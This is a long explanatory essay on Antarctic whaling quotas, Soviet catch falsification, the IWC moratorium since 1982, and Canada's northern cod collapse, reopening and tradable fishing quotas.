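|---|---|---|---|
| 1955/56 | 14,500, as a first step | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1958/59 | lower, with no figure | 15,000 | 15,301 |
| 1963/64 | below 2,500 for fin whales, with no estimate for sei whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | as for 1963/64 | none; 8,000 by a voluntary agreement | about 7,000 |
| 1965/66 | about 2,500, unless further cuts became binding | 4,500 | 4,089 |

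Some delegates who wanted a limit of 4,000 units voted for 10,000 in 1963. They expected the whaling countries to object to the lower figure, and an objection would have returned the limit to 15,000. In 1964 the United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units, Norway and Iceland 6,000, and Japan and the Soviet Union 8,500. No proposal won three-quarters of the votes, so there was no official limit that year, although the commission had promised to follow the science by then. FAO had already warned that it would stop helping if the commission used the research only for "the more efficient destruction of the resource". The chairman of the scientific committee, Johan Ruud of Norway, resigned because the commission kept ignoring its advice.

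Tønnessen and Johnsen observed that the commission lowered the limit only when the fleets had failed to fill it. The cut to 4,500 units in 1965 was more serious, since Japan and the Soviet Union had each just reported taking almost all of their shares of the 8,000-unit limit. The commission also banned killing blue whales throughout the southern hemisphere and committed to bringing the total catch below the sustainable yield by 1967/68. In 1966 the scientists put that yield at 3,000 to 3,500 units and asked for a limit well below 3,000 so that fin whales could recover. The commission set limits of 3,500 and then 3,200, which were finally within the range of the scientists' estimate but left no room for recovery.

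The commission kept the blue whale unit (BWU) for several more years, although scientists had been asking for separate limits for each species since the 1950s. Norway and the Netherlands opposed separate limits at first, and the commission later called the unit the only practical method. Limits by species replaced it in the Antarctic from the 1972/73 season, when, according to Holt, "there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean".

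### What the Soviet fleets really caught

All these limits, and most of the science behind them, relied on figures reported by the whaling countries. The Soviet Union had been reporting false figures since 1948. The Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov published an account of the deception in 1994. Berzin, a biologist, had worked with the fleets, and the editors' introduction to his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, describes a speech to 1,500 scientists that amounted to "a national confession".

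Ivashchenko and Clapham later reconstructed the catches from secret industry reports in Russian archives, interviews with former whalers and scientists, and the commission's records. They estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales worldwide and left 178,726 of them out of the official reports (about 177,130 elsewhere in the same paper). Most of the unreported catches came from the Antarctic.

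| Soviet catch in the Antarctic, 1946 to 1986 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The unreported humpbacks alone come to about 18,400 blue whale units, more than the commission allowed all countries combined in any single season. Most of the damage happened within a few years. In the 1959/60 and 1960/61 seasons, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic, although the humpback season lasted only four days a year. Official statistics for those two seasons recorded 2,056 humpbacks for the factory fleets of all countries. Coastal whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, which hunted the same populations, closed because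 they had run out of whales.

Fin whales are the exception, because the Soviet Union reported about 8,000 more than it killed. The extra fin whales may have helped to account for the oil and meat from whales the crews could not legally have killed. Another suggestion is that inflated figures would have made the season close early and left the Soviet fleets alone on the whaling grounds, but Ivashchenko and Clapham made a quick check and did not find enough over-reporting for that.

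Soviet planners set each fleet an output target without considering how many whales were left. Crews that met the target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and the planners often took one year's catch as the next year's target, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. Unlike the boats in the fishery model, a state-owned fleet could keep hunting at a loss as long as it met its target, although internal reports suggest that the large new fleets made money in the 1960s.

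In 1962 scientists with one fleet wrote that three populations of humpbacks were "almost completely wiped out". Some officials tried to enforce the rules. In 1966 inspectors with another fleet, on the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* in the North Pacific, reported that its crews had killed 4,391 of their 6,006 whales illegally and that the fleet had still missed its target. Two years later a deputy minister sent the fleet a telegram calling the hunting of undersized whales unacceptable, and a second telegram, which arrived at the same time, suggested adding 12,000 tons to the target. The inspectors issued warnings, the captains began avoiding nursing females, and for three days they caught nothing. The ministry then told everyone to make sure the fleet met its target.

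False reports also led the commission to make a harmful rule. It had banned the killing of sperm whales shorter than 38 feet, which protected most females because they are much smaller than males. Soviet crews in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized females and recorded many as males. The other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and the commission lowered the minimum to 30 feet to shift some of the hunting to females. This let whalers legally kill more females, though hunting had already badly depleted them.

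### Suspicions and observers

Many people in the industry suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating, but apparently nobody guessed how much. By 1961/62 it had four factory fleets in the Antarctic for a self-set maximum of 3,000 units, which two fleets could easily have caught. Researchers had fired numbered metal tags into humpbacks to track them, and Soviet crews reported finding one of these tags in a sperm whale and another in a fin whale. When Holt and his two colleagues analysed the catches, the Soviet figures made so little sense that they ignored most of them. A Soviet captain, Alexei Solyanik, advised Holt not to waste too much time on the figures. Norwegian whalers discussed their suspicions privately in 1960 but did not raise them at the commission because they feared the Soviet Union would walk out.

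Norway had proposed in 1955 that each factory ship carry an observer from another country who reported to the commission. The necessary amendment to the convention took effect only in 1959, after every member had ratified it. The Soviet Union then refused to discuss details until Norway and the Netherlands had rejoined the convention, and later until all five governments had ratified the agreement on shares of the quota. The five governments finally agreed on an observer scheme in 1963, too late to get anyone aboard that season. The next year the Soviet Union demanded a larger share of the quota before it would accept observers, and Japan refused to renegotiate until the Soviet Union had accepted them. The scheme expired in 1966 without any observer having sailed.

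The commission accepted a new scheme in 1971, and it began in 1972. The delay had benefited the Soviet fleets, which caught 2,674 units in 1968/69 against a quota of less than 1,000. The excess was more than half of the 3,200-unit limit for all countries, so setting that limit in line with the scientists' estimate of the sustainable yield was not enough to keep the real catch below the estimate.

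Japanese whalers also had reasons to resist observers. In 1964 the commission's scientists noticed that the official records listed suspiciously many whales, especially sperm whales, at or just above the minimum length, and called them "stretched whales". A former whaling station manager and the Japanese scientist Toshio Kasuya later described how land stations routinely falsified the length and sex of sperm whales. On the factory fleets, catcher crews earned more for large whales, and by one account they killed several in a day and delivered only the biggest. A later estimate put the number of unreported whales at several hundred per fleet. Ivashchenko and Clapham consider the extent of the cheating on Japanese factory fleets unclear, and nobody has yet produced records like the Soviet ones.

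Under the 1972 scheme, Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet Union at the time, and some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them. Large-scale illegal hunting stopped, but *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) notes that some continued. Crews killed at least 17 blue whales illegally in the scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher boat with a forbidden whale would radio ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour or so it took to cut the animal up beyond recognition.

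## 1972 to 2026: the moratorium on commercial whaling

After separate limits for each species replaced the blue whale unit, crews could no longer legally kill a rare whale and count it against a shared total. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The commission refused, and from 1975 it set limits by stock (the whales of one species in a particular area). It banned hunting of any stock more than 10% below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Whalers could take up to 90% of that yield from larger stocks.

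Scientists often did not know a stock's size or yield, so members kept arguing about catch limits. In 1979 they banned factory ships from hunting any whale except the minke, the smallest species the fleets wanted. Meanwhile, countries with no whaling industry were joining the International Whaling Commission, and in July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons: scientific uncertainty made limits hard to agree on, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

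### Paragraph 10(e)

The members put the moratorium into paragraph 10(e) of the convention's schedule, which contains its binding rules. The moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. The commission was to make a comprehensive assessment of its effect on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990.

The paragraph committed members only to considering a change. The zero catch limits had no expiry date, so they would stay until three-quarters of those voting agreed to replace them. The same rule that had let a few whaling countries block lower limits in the 1950s now let just over a quarter of those voting block higher ones.

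The moratorium doesn't cover subsistence hunts in Greenland, Alaska, eastern Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines, which have their own limits. It also doesn't cover dolphins and other small species. Hunters kill more than 100,000 of these animals a year, according to Greenpeace, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

### A formula for safe catches

The commission's scientists spent eight years on a replacement for the 1975 rules, called the Revised Management Procedure. It needs only a record of past catches and regular surveys of the stock. If N is the number of whales alive and K the number before hunting, the formula at its centre gives a catch limit of

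L = 3μ(N/K − 0.54)N

Here μ is a measure of the stock's productivity, close to the share that whalers could take each year at the maximum sustainable yield. If N/K is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. For the fishery model's imaginary herd, K is 200,000 and μ is about 2.5%. At 100,000 whales, the formula allows no catch, while a limit based on maximum sustainable yield would allow 2,500. At 120,000, the formula allows 540. If whalers always took the full limit, the herd would settle at about 145,000 and yield 2,000 whales a year.

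Nobody knows μ, N or K exactly. The procedure therefore calculates the limit for a wide range of values, gives more weight to values that fit the catches and surveys, and picks a result slightly below the middle. Poor data usually lower the limit, and if governments stop surveying a stock, its limit eventually falls to zero. In the 1950s, Slijper used the same lack of knowledge as an argument against cutting the catch.

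Hammond and Donovan describe how the scientists tested the formula on simulated populations, including cases where the catch records or surveys were wrong. The commission chose a cautious setting, under which the stock in the main test is typically at 72% of its original size after a century.

In 1993 the scientific committee unanimously recommended the procedure, according to a notice by the US National Marine Fisheries Service. The commission did not adopt it until 1994, and Hammond resigned as the committee's chairman in the meantime, as Ruud had done in the 1960s. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) reported that Mexico, Ireland and India had reservations but did not block the consensus. At the same 1994 meeting, members declared most of the ocean south of 40 degrees south a sanctuary, closing it to commercial whaling regardless of the limits the procedure might give.

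### Twelve years of talks about inspectors

Members had agreed not to use the formula until they also had an inspection system. A working group began designing one in 1994. Seven years later it still had not settled how many international observers to require, how to track ships, how quickly crews should report their catches, or who would pay.

In 2004 the commission's chairman proposed a compromise. For an initial period, perhaps five years, whaling would resume only in national waters, with inspectors and observers on every boat where practical. Governments would keep a DNA profile of each whale killed legally, so that officials could test meat in shops and detect any from other whales. Paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a fixed date. Some members objected to tying inspection to ending the moratorium, and others found the checks too weak. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would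 also have lifted the ban. It received 23 votes in favor and 29 against, short of the 39 it needed.

The working group gave up in 2006. That June, the whaling countries and their allies voted 33 to 32 to pass a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", as Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported. The declaration could not change the schedule, so the catch limits stayed at zero.

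Another attempt at a deal failed in 2010. Masayuki Komatsu, a former Japanese negotiator at the commission, describes it in *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan* (2019). Japan would have cut its quota from 1,454 whales to 427, Norway from 885 to 600, and Iceland from 350 to 160, in return for an eventual end to the moratorium. Japan said the main obstacle was a demand that it stop whaling in the Antarctic by a set date, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). The deal would have allowed the three countries to kill 1,187 whales. They killed 1,121 in the 2010 seasons without it, so the deal would have changed their legal position more than their catch.

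### How whaling continued

The table adds up catches from two International Whaling Commission lists, *Total catches since 1986* and the later *Total catches*. Figures for 2023 come from *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling.

| Legal basis | Country | Years | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway | 1986–87 and 1993–2023 | 16,634 |
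| Objection | Soviet Union | 1985/86–1986/87 | 6,056 |
| Objection | Japan | 1985/86–1987 | 5,519 |
| Reservation | Iceland | 2006–2023 | 1,478 |
| Special permits for science | Japan | 1987–2019 | 17,637 |
| Special permits for science | Iceland, Norway and South Korea | 1986–2007 | 920 |
| Outside the commission | Japan | 2019–2023 | 1,430 |

The total is 49,674 whales in 38 years, only slightly more than whalers killed in the Antarctic in the single season of 1937/38.

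Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union had used their right to object, so the zero catch limits did not bind them. The Soviet and Japanese fleets killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in each of the next two seasons. The United States then threatened to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection. Norway faced possible American sanctions on its seafood and suspended its commercial hunt after 1987, but kept its objection. The Soviet Union stopped hunting too. In 1987/88 the Antarctic catch fell to 273.

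The threats had less effect on later whaling. Japan's 273 whales were the first it caught under its special permits. Norway also issued permits, for 289 whales in all, and in 1993 resumed commercial whaling under its earlier objection.

Iceland had not objected in 1982 within the ninety days allowed, and it left the commission in 1992. After two failed attempts, it rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from paragraph 10(e). Many members considered this contrary to international law, because leaving and returning had given Iceland an exemption it could no longer get as a member. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and exported most of the meat to Japan.

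### Science and the International Court of Justice

Japan's Antarctic catch under its research permits rose to 866 in 2005/06, and the meat went on sale.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. The court accepted in 2014 that research could involve killing whales, but found that the size and design of Japan's programme were not reasonable for its stated aims. The yearly target was 1,035 whales, yet the fleet killed only 103 in 2012/13 and the government did not change the plan, which made it hard to believe that the research needed the full target. The court ruled that the programme was not for scientific research and so breached the moratorium, and ordered Japan to end it.

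Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. The next season it began a new programme with a target of 333 whales a year. The judgment had lowered the target by two-thirds, but it was still higher than the catch in any of the old programme's last four seasons, when the fleet killed 173, 267, 103 and 251 whales.

A trade ruling reduced Japan's sei whale hunt more sharply. In 2018 a committee of the treaty on trade in endangered species decided that Japan was breaking the treaty by landing sei whales from the high seas for mainly commercial purposes. Japan then confined the hunt to its own waters, and the yearly catch fell from 134 to 25.

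### Japan leaves

In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow whaling on stocks that its scientists judged healthy. Japan gave notice in December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The Government of Japan promised in its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) to hunt only abundant species in its own waters and to calculate its limits by the Revised Management Procedure.

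Japan's first limit was 227 whales, but the commission lists 256 killed commercially in the second half of 2019. The government had probably raised the limit during the season, because the total included 187 Bryde's whales, the same number as the yearly limit for that species in later years.

Once Japan had left the convention, it could no longer use special permits to justify whaling in the Antarctic, and Komatsu writes that Japan feared lawsuits if it hunted on the high seas. Its departure from the commission ended the Antarctic hunt, which the commission's resolutions and the court had failed to do. In 2024, Japan added fin whales to its list with a limit of 59, although the commission's scientists had not agreed on how many lived in the North Pacific. The Fisheries Agency of Japan reports a catch of 30 that year.

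### Fewer buyers

Norway set itself a quota of 1,278 minke whales in 2019, and its crews killed 429. In 2023 they killed 507 against a quota of 1,000. Between 2014 and 2023 they never used more than 67% of a year's quota. The number of boats fell from 31 in 2005 to nine in 2023, even though the government paid for freezers and advertising and gave tax relief on fuel.

Japan's government set aside 5.7 billion yen for whaling in 2019, and Komatsu expected the catch to bring in about 1 billion yen. Before the 2024 season, Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold whale meat in cold storage. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly for lack of profit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

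Norway's quotas have for years been too high to restrain its crews, so weak demand now protects the whales there more than the quotas do. But demand was still strong in the 1980s. The Soviet and Japanese fleets each reported exactly the same Antarctic catch in 1986/87 as in 1985/86, which suggests that they were filling fixed allowances. The moratorium and the American threats, unlike weak demand, can explain why those hunts shrank so abruptly in 1987. The ban may also have caused some of the later decline in demand, because it kept whale meat scarce for years and trade restrictions closed most foreign markets.

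### Which whales recovered

Biologists' estimates, most of them with wide margins of error, show a very uneven recovery.

| Population | Protected from | Low point | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback, western South Atlantic | 1963 | about 450 in the 1950s | about 25,000 in 2019 |
| Antarctic blue | 1965 | about 360 in the early 1970s | about 2,300 in 1998 |
| Gray, eastern North Pacific | 1930s | unknown | about 27,000 in 2016, 13,000 in 2025 |
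| North Atlantic right | 1930s | unknown | about 380 in 2024 |
| Antarctic minke | 1986 | never heavily depleted | about 515,000 around 2000 |

The humpbacks are back to more than 90% of their estimated number before whaling, whereas the blue whales had reached about 1% of theirs. Crews also saw more humpbacks than blue whales in a survey of part of the Antarctic that Japan's Institute of Cetacean Research reported in March 2026. They counted 1,234 humpbacks, 456 fin whales and 48 blue whales, but these are sightings along a ship's route, not population estimates.

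The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. That is doubtful for the four most depleted populations in the table, because all of them had legal protection at least twenty years before 1986. For the humpbacks and blue whales, the end of large-scale Soviet cheating after 1972 probably mattered more. The moratorium gave new protection mainly to minke and Bryde's whales, and to the fin, sei and sperm whales that crews were still hunting in some areas. It has also kept commercial hunters away from the humpbacks now that there are enough to be worth hunting.

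A ban on hunting does nothing about other causes of death. Ships and fishing gear kill North Atlantic right whales, which remain close to extinction after ninety years of protection. The gray whale population fell by half in under a decade, mainly because the whales' food in the Arctic became scarcer.

### Was the moratorium meant to end?

The whaling countries argue that a temporary measure has become permanent without scientific grounds. The convention's stated purpose is to conserve whales and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". Paragraph 10(e) provided for a review, and by 1994 the commission had accepted a formula that could produce safe limits for some stocks. That year it still refused Japan an interim allowance of 50 minke whales for four coastal communities, by 14 votes to 9, according to an International Whaling Commission press release. In its statement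 on leaving, Japan blamed members who insisted on "zero tolerance" of whaling. Komatsu goes further and calls the moratorium illegal.

Supporters of the ban reply that a safe limit protects nothing if nobody can check the catch. The commission's history of hidden catches and delayed observers supports their argument. The whaling countries now set their own limits and supervise their own crews. Norway uses a less cautious setting of the formula than the commission approved, and since 2023 it has not required automatic monitoring boxes on its boats, as the Environmental Investigation Agency notes. Iceland adopted the approved setting only in 2024.

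That past cheating is a good reason to demand observers, but a weaker reason to say that no quota could ever be checked. A few boats hunting near the coast, with observers aboard and a DNA record of every whale, would be much easier to supervise than the Antarctic factory fleets were in 1960. Some governments oppose commercial whaling on principle, and no inspection system would have won their votes. Japan is right that science alone no longer decides the matter. But in 1982 there were no agreed limits, and that was a scientific reason to stop. The three-quarters rule has kept the ban in place, but the whaling countries accepted that rule in 1946 and used it for years to their own advantage.

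### The limits in 2026

Japan's limit for 2026 is 412 whales: 145 minke, 153 Bryde's, 56 sei and 58 fin, according to World Animal News' *Japan's 2026 Whaling Season Underway As 412 Whales Face Slaughter*. Officials calculate the limits by the commission's method and subtract the minke whales they expect fishermen to net by accident, 22 in 2026, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. Norway's quota was 1,157 minke whales in 2024. Iceland's whalers went out again in June 2026. Government scientists there advised a maximum catch of 150 fin and 168 minke whales.

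The commission met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four co-sponsors, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that set out a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Members had withdrawn a similar proposal in 2024, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records. The three-quarters rule also blocked a measure backed by opponents of whaling, a proposed sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which fell four votes short. Iceland's government has said it will introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

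## 1977 to 2026: fishing quotas and fishing moratoria

Until the 1970s most of the world's sea fish, like the Antarctic whales, were open to anyone. A coastal country usually controlled only the first few miles of water, and foreign trawlers could fish just beyond. In January 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States did the same a few weeks later, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal country the same right. Within its zone a government can set a catch limit, divide it into quotas, keep foreign ships out and prosecute its own crews. The whaling commission had only the first of these powers. Canada's northern cod fishery nevertheless collapsed fifteen years after the country took control of it.

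### How Canada lost the northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the yearly catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign factory trawlers took most of it. The stock was badly depleted by 1977. Canada excluded most of the foreign ships and set a cautious target of catching about a fifth of the available fish each year, well below the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The stock grew, and Canadian companies and the government invested in trawlers and processing plants.

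Limiting the catch to one-fifth of the stock depends on knowing how large the stock is. Scientists estimated this from the ages of the fish in the catch, surveys by research ships, and how much the trawlers caught per hour. The surveys varied a lot from year to year, so scientists relied heavily on the trawlers' steadier catch rates. But trawler crews sought out dense shoals of cod, and they kept getting better at finding them.

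The fishery model allows for this through the exponent β, which measures how the catch per hour responds to the density of the stock. If β is 1, halving the stock halves the catch per hour. If it is 0.3, an invented figure for a fish that gathers in shoals, halving the stock lowers the catch per hour by only 19%. If crews also become 4% more effective each year over a five-year decline, the catch per hour falls by about 1%. A scientist relying on catch per hour would think the stock was stable when half the fish had gone. If the stock estimate is then twice the true number, a limit meant to take a fifth of the fish takes two-fifths.

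Inshore fishermen, who used traps and nets near the coast and could not follow the shoals, noticed their catches falling. In 1986 their association paid three biologists to review the official estimates, who concluded that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists came to a similar view in early 1989. They found that the fleets had been catching cod at about twice the target rate or more, and said that meeting the target would mean cutting the limit from 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to 125,000 in 1989. The government set the 1989 limit at 235,000 to avoid closing plants and laying off crews, and the limit was still about 190,000 in 1991. The whaling commission had also made gradual cuts when its scientists advised steep ones.

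In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, intending to reopen it after two years. The job losses are usually put at 30,000, as in Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026). The main federal support programme, which began in 1994 and also covered other Atlantic fisheries, had a budget of 1.9 billion Canadian dollars. Newfoundland and Labrador's population fell by about 10% between the 1991 and 2001 censuses. Snow crab and shrimp became more plentiful, and the catch was soon worth more than the cod had been, but fishing for them employed fewer people.

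Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. The water was unusually cold around 1990, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. The department's current model puts M, the death rate from causes other than fishing, at 2.5 for cod aged five and over at the worst point, between 1992 and 1994. At that rate, 92% of them would have died within a year even without fishing (1 − e^−2.5). Some of these deaths may have been unreported catches, which this kind of model has difficulty distinguishing from other deaths. Fishing had already made the stock less able to survive a bad period, whatever share of the final deaths it caused.

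### Thirty-two years of closure

The spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) was lowest in 1995, grew between 2010 and 2016, and then stayed about the same until 2024. Canada never stopped cod fishing completely. It allowed small inshore fisheries in most years, and crews landed about 10,000 tonnes a year in the late 2010s. These catches probably did not delay the recovery much. The fishing mortality rate (F) has been below 0.05 since 2004, while the natural mortality rate (M) has averaged 0.47 since 1995, enough to kill 37% of the older fish each year. Fishing therefore caused only about a tenth of the deaths.

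The simple fishery model assumes a depleted stock has a fixed growth rate and predicts a steady recovery once harvesting stops. But the cod's growth rate changed with its food supply, and fur seals began declining again for reasons that had little to do with hunting.

Two neighbouring stocks have done worse. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026), cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been below the official danger line since 1990 and were at 30% of it in 2025. Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland's south coast in 1993 and reopened it in 1997. The department's scientists say this stock has been below its danger line since 2000, and *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that it showed no sign of recovery.

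### The disputed reopening

Canada ended the northern cod moratorium in 2024, after its scientists had changed both their model and the threshold below which they consider the stock to be in danger. The old threshold was the average spawning stock of the 1980s. In 2021 the stock was at about half that level, in what the fisheries department calls the critical zone. The new threshold is 40% of the spawning stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. It is much lower than the old one, which is the main reason the cod moved out of the critical zone.

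The latest assessment's figures imply that the line is roughly 238,000 tonnes (its estimate of the spawning stock divided by the ratio it gives). The "healthy" zone starts at twice that, about 475,000 tonnes. The estimate for early 2026 is 542,000 tonnes, with a margin of error from 423,000 to 696,000, and the department gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone. The stock is still a little below the level that would give the largest sustainable catch.

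The table uses the commercial limits listed in SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* and the assessment's stock estimates. Total removals are the commercial limit plus recreational, Indigenous and foreign catches. The 2026 figure comes from Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), a statement by a conservation charity.

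| Season | Commercial limit, tonnes | Total removals, tonnes | Spawning stock, tonnes | Removals as share of spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 18,000 | 21,317 | 338,000 | 6% |
| 2025/26 | 38,000 | 42,867 | 449,000 | 10% |
| 2026/27 | 59,000 | more than 65,000 | 542,000 | 12% |

The commercial limit has more than tripled while the stock has grown by 60%. Oceana Canada accuses the department of overstating the recovery by moving its benchmarks, and points to shortages of older fish and capelin. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, also objected to the increase. In its announcement, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada defends a 12% harvest rate as sustainable and based on peer-reviewed science.

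The department's own scientists largely agree with the critics about the benchmarks. They write in their assessment that the stock's official status has improved more with each revision than the amount of fish would justify. They also found that fishermen were returning fewer tags from marked cod than the larger catches should have produced. They couldn't tell whether the stock was larger than they thought or people had stopped sending in tags, so they left out all tagging data since 2020. Nobody measures the recreational catch directly, although the government has just expanded that fishery to seven days a week.

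But the fish have increased too, and a catch of 12% is far below what the fleets took in the late 1980s. The scientists projected the stock to 2029 under several levels of removals. With no fish removed, the stock had a 21% chance of shrinking. With 64,301 tonnes removed, close to the amount now allowed, it had a 44% chance of shrinking and a 5% chance of falling back into the critical zone. These figures assume that capelin stay as plentiful as in the past three years, when they were near their highest level since the collapse. A slump in capelin would make the new limit much riskier, and scientists can't predict capelin well.

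The government also cut the inshore fleet's share of the catch from 80% to 70% and raised the share of the larger offshore boats from 10% to 20%. Because the total limit rose, every group could still catch more than the year before, which made it easier to win support for the change. If the stock shrinks and the limit has to fall, each group will have a larger catch to defend.

### How individual quotas end the race

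Halibut crews in Alaska raced for a shared catch limit much as the Antarctic whalers had, and by the early 1990s managers in the main areas opened the season for only two or three days a year. Boats went out in bad weather because missing a day meant losing at least a third of the season. They landed the year's halibut all at once, so most of it had to be frozen and sold cheaply. After Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995, the season lasted eight months.

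The economist Francis Christy proposed such quotas for fisheries in the 1970s, about forty years after the whaling companies gave them to their own expeditions. Most programmes give each holder a percentage of the catch limit. Someone with 1% of a 10,000-tonne limit may land 100 tonnes at any time in the season, so they can wait for calm weather or a better price.

Trading then moves quota to the boats that can catch fish most cheaply. Suppose fish sell for $5 a kilogram, and catching a kilogram costs one boat owner $2 and another $4. The second owner earns $1 a kilogram by fishing, but can earn $2 by leasing the quota to the first owner for $2 a kilogram. The first owner still makes $1 a kilogram on the extra catch. Both owners gain and one fewer boat fishes, although its crew may lose their jobs.

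A percentage share is also worth more if the limit is likely to rise, so its holder has the reason Hilborn described to accept a few lean years. This works only if holders believe they will keep their shares, and the whalers of 1963 had no such assurance.

### Testing tradable quotas

Tradable quotas, often called catch shares, spread quickly from the late 1970s, especially in New Zealand, Australia, Iceland and Alaska. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) tested whether these quotas protect fish, using catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. Only 121 of the fisheries had tradable quotas by 2003. The paper counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by that measure, and those with tradable quotas were about half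 as likely to have collapsed as the others.

To check whether governments had introduced quotas where fisheries were already in better condition, the researchers looked at the years before the quotas and reported that fisheries in both groups had been heading towards collapse in much the same way. They also compared quota fisheries only with others in the same ecosystems or of the same kinds of fish, matched them to similar fisheries, and followed individual fisheries before and after the change. In a first comparison, quota fisheries were 13.7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. Matching reduced the difference to about 7 points, plus roughly another half a point for each year the quotas had been in force. Among fisheries without tradable quotas, the proportion that had collapsed grew by 0.54 points a year, so the yearly effect was about large enough to stop the trend. The researchers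 calculated that if every fishery had switched to tradable quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

That last figure applies the experience of about one fishery in a hundred to all the rest. Countries like Iceland and New Zealand have capable governments and good fisheries scientists, and matching by species doesn't remove that advantage. The study used catches because nobody had comparable figures for the number of fish. A catch can fall because a government has cut it to let the stock recover, but the researchers argued that such errors made their test harder to pass.

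A more serious problem is that tradable quotas always come with a cap on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked. The study therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the cap and how much from dividing it into quotas. In *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries* (2010), Timothy Essington found that catches and fishing rates became steadier after fisheries divided the cap, but the average stock did not clearly grow. Individual quotas probably help mainly by making it easier to keep to a cap, and the level of the cap still determines how many fish survive.

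The evidence that quotas slow the race is stronger. In *Slowing the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith paired 39 American catch-share fisheries with similar ones that had not adopted catch shares at the time, and measured how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each. Bad weather or a price rise that lengthened the season everywhere would have affected both fisheries in a pair, so it would explain little of the difference between them. On average, crews with individual quotas took about one month longer to land 80% of the year's catch.

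The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper fish caught by boats that also had quotas for more valuable ones. Birkenbach and colleagues suggest that crews caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

### Who owns the quota, and what goes overboard

As trading concentrates quotas in fewer hands, the boats that disappear are often small, and a village can lose its fishing rights when a few owners sell. Governments usually give the first shares away to people with a record of catching fish, so later generations have to buy theirs. Birkenbach, in *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*, accepts these concerns as fair and notes that the Pacific groundfish programme includes measures against the kind of consolidation that occurred in New England. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008)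 mentions two remedies that have sometimes worked: a limit on how much quota anyone may own, and community-owned quotas. Both reduce the savings from trading because they keep boats fishing whose owners would otherwise have sold their quota.

In one of the best-known cases of cheating, Carlos Rafael, who owned one of New England's largest fleets, pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsifying his records for about 355 tonnes of fish. His boats had caught species for which quota was scarce, and he had reported many of them as haddock, for which it was plentiful. Soviet whalers had disguised protected whales in the same way. New England's cod remained badly depleted after the region switched to catch shares in 2010.

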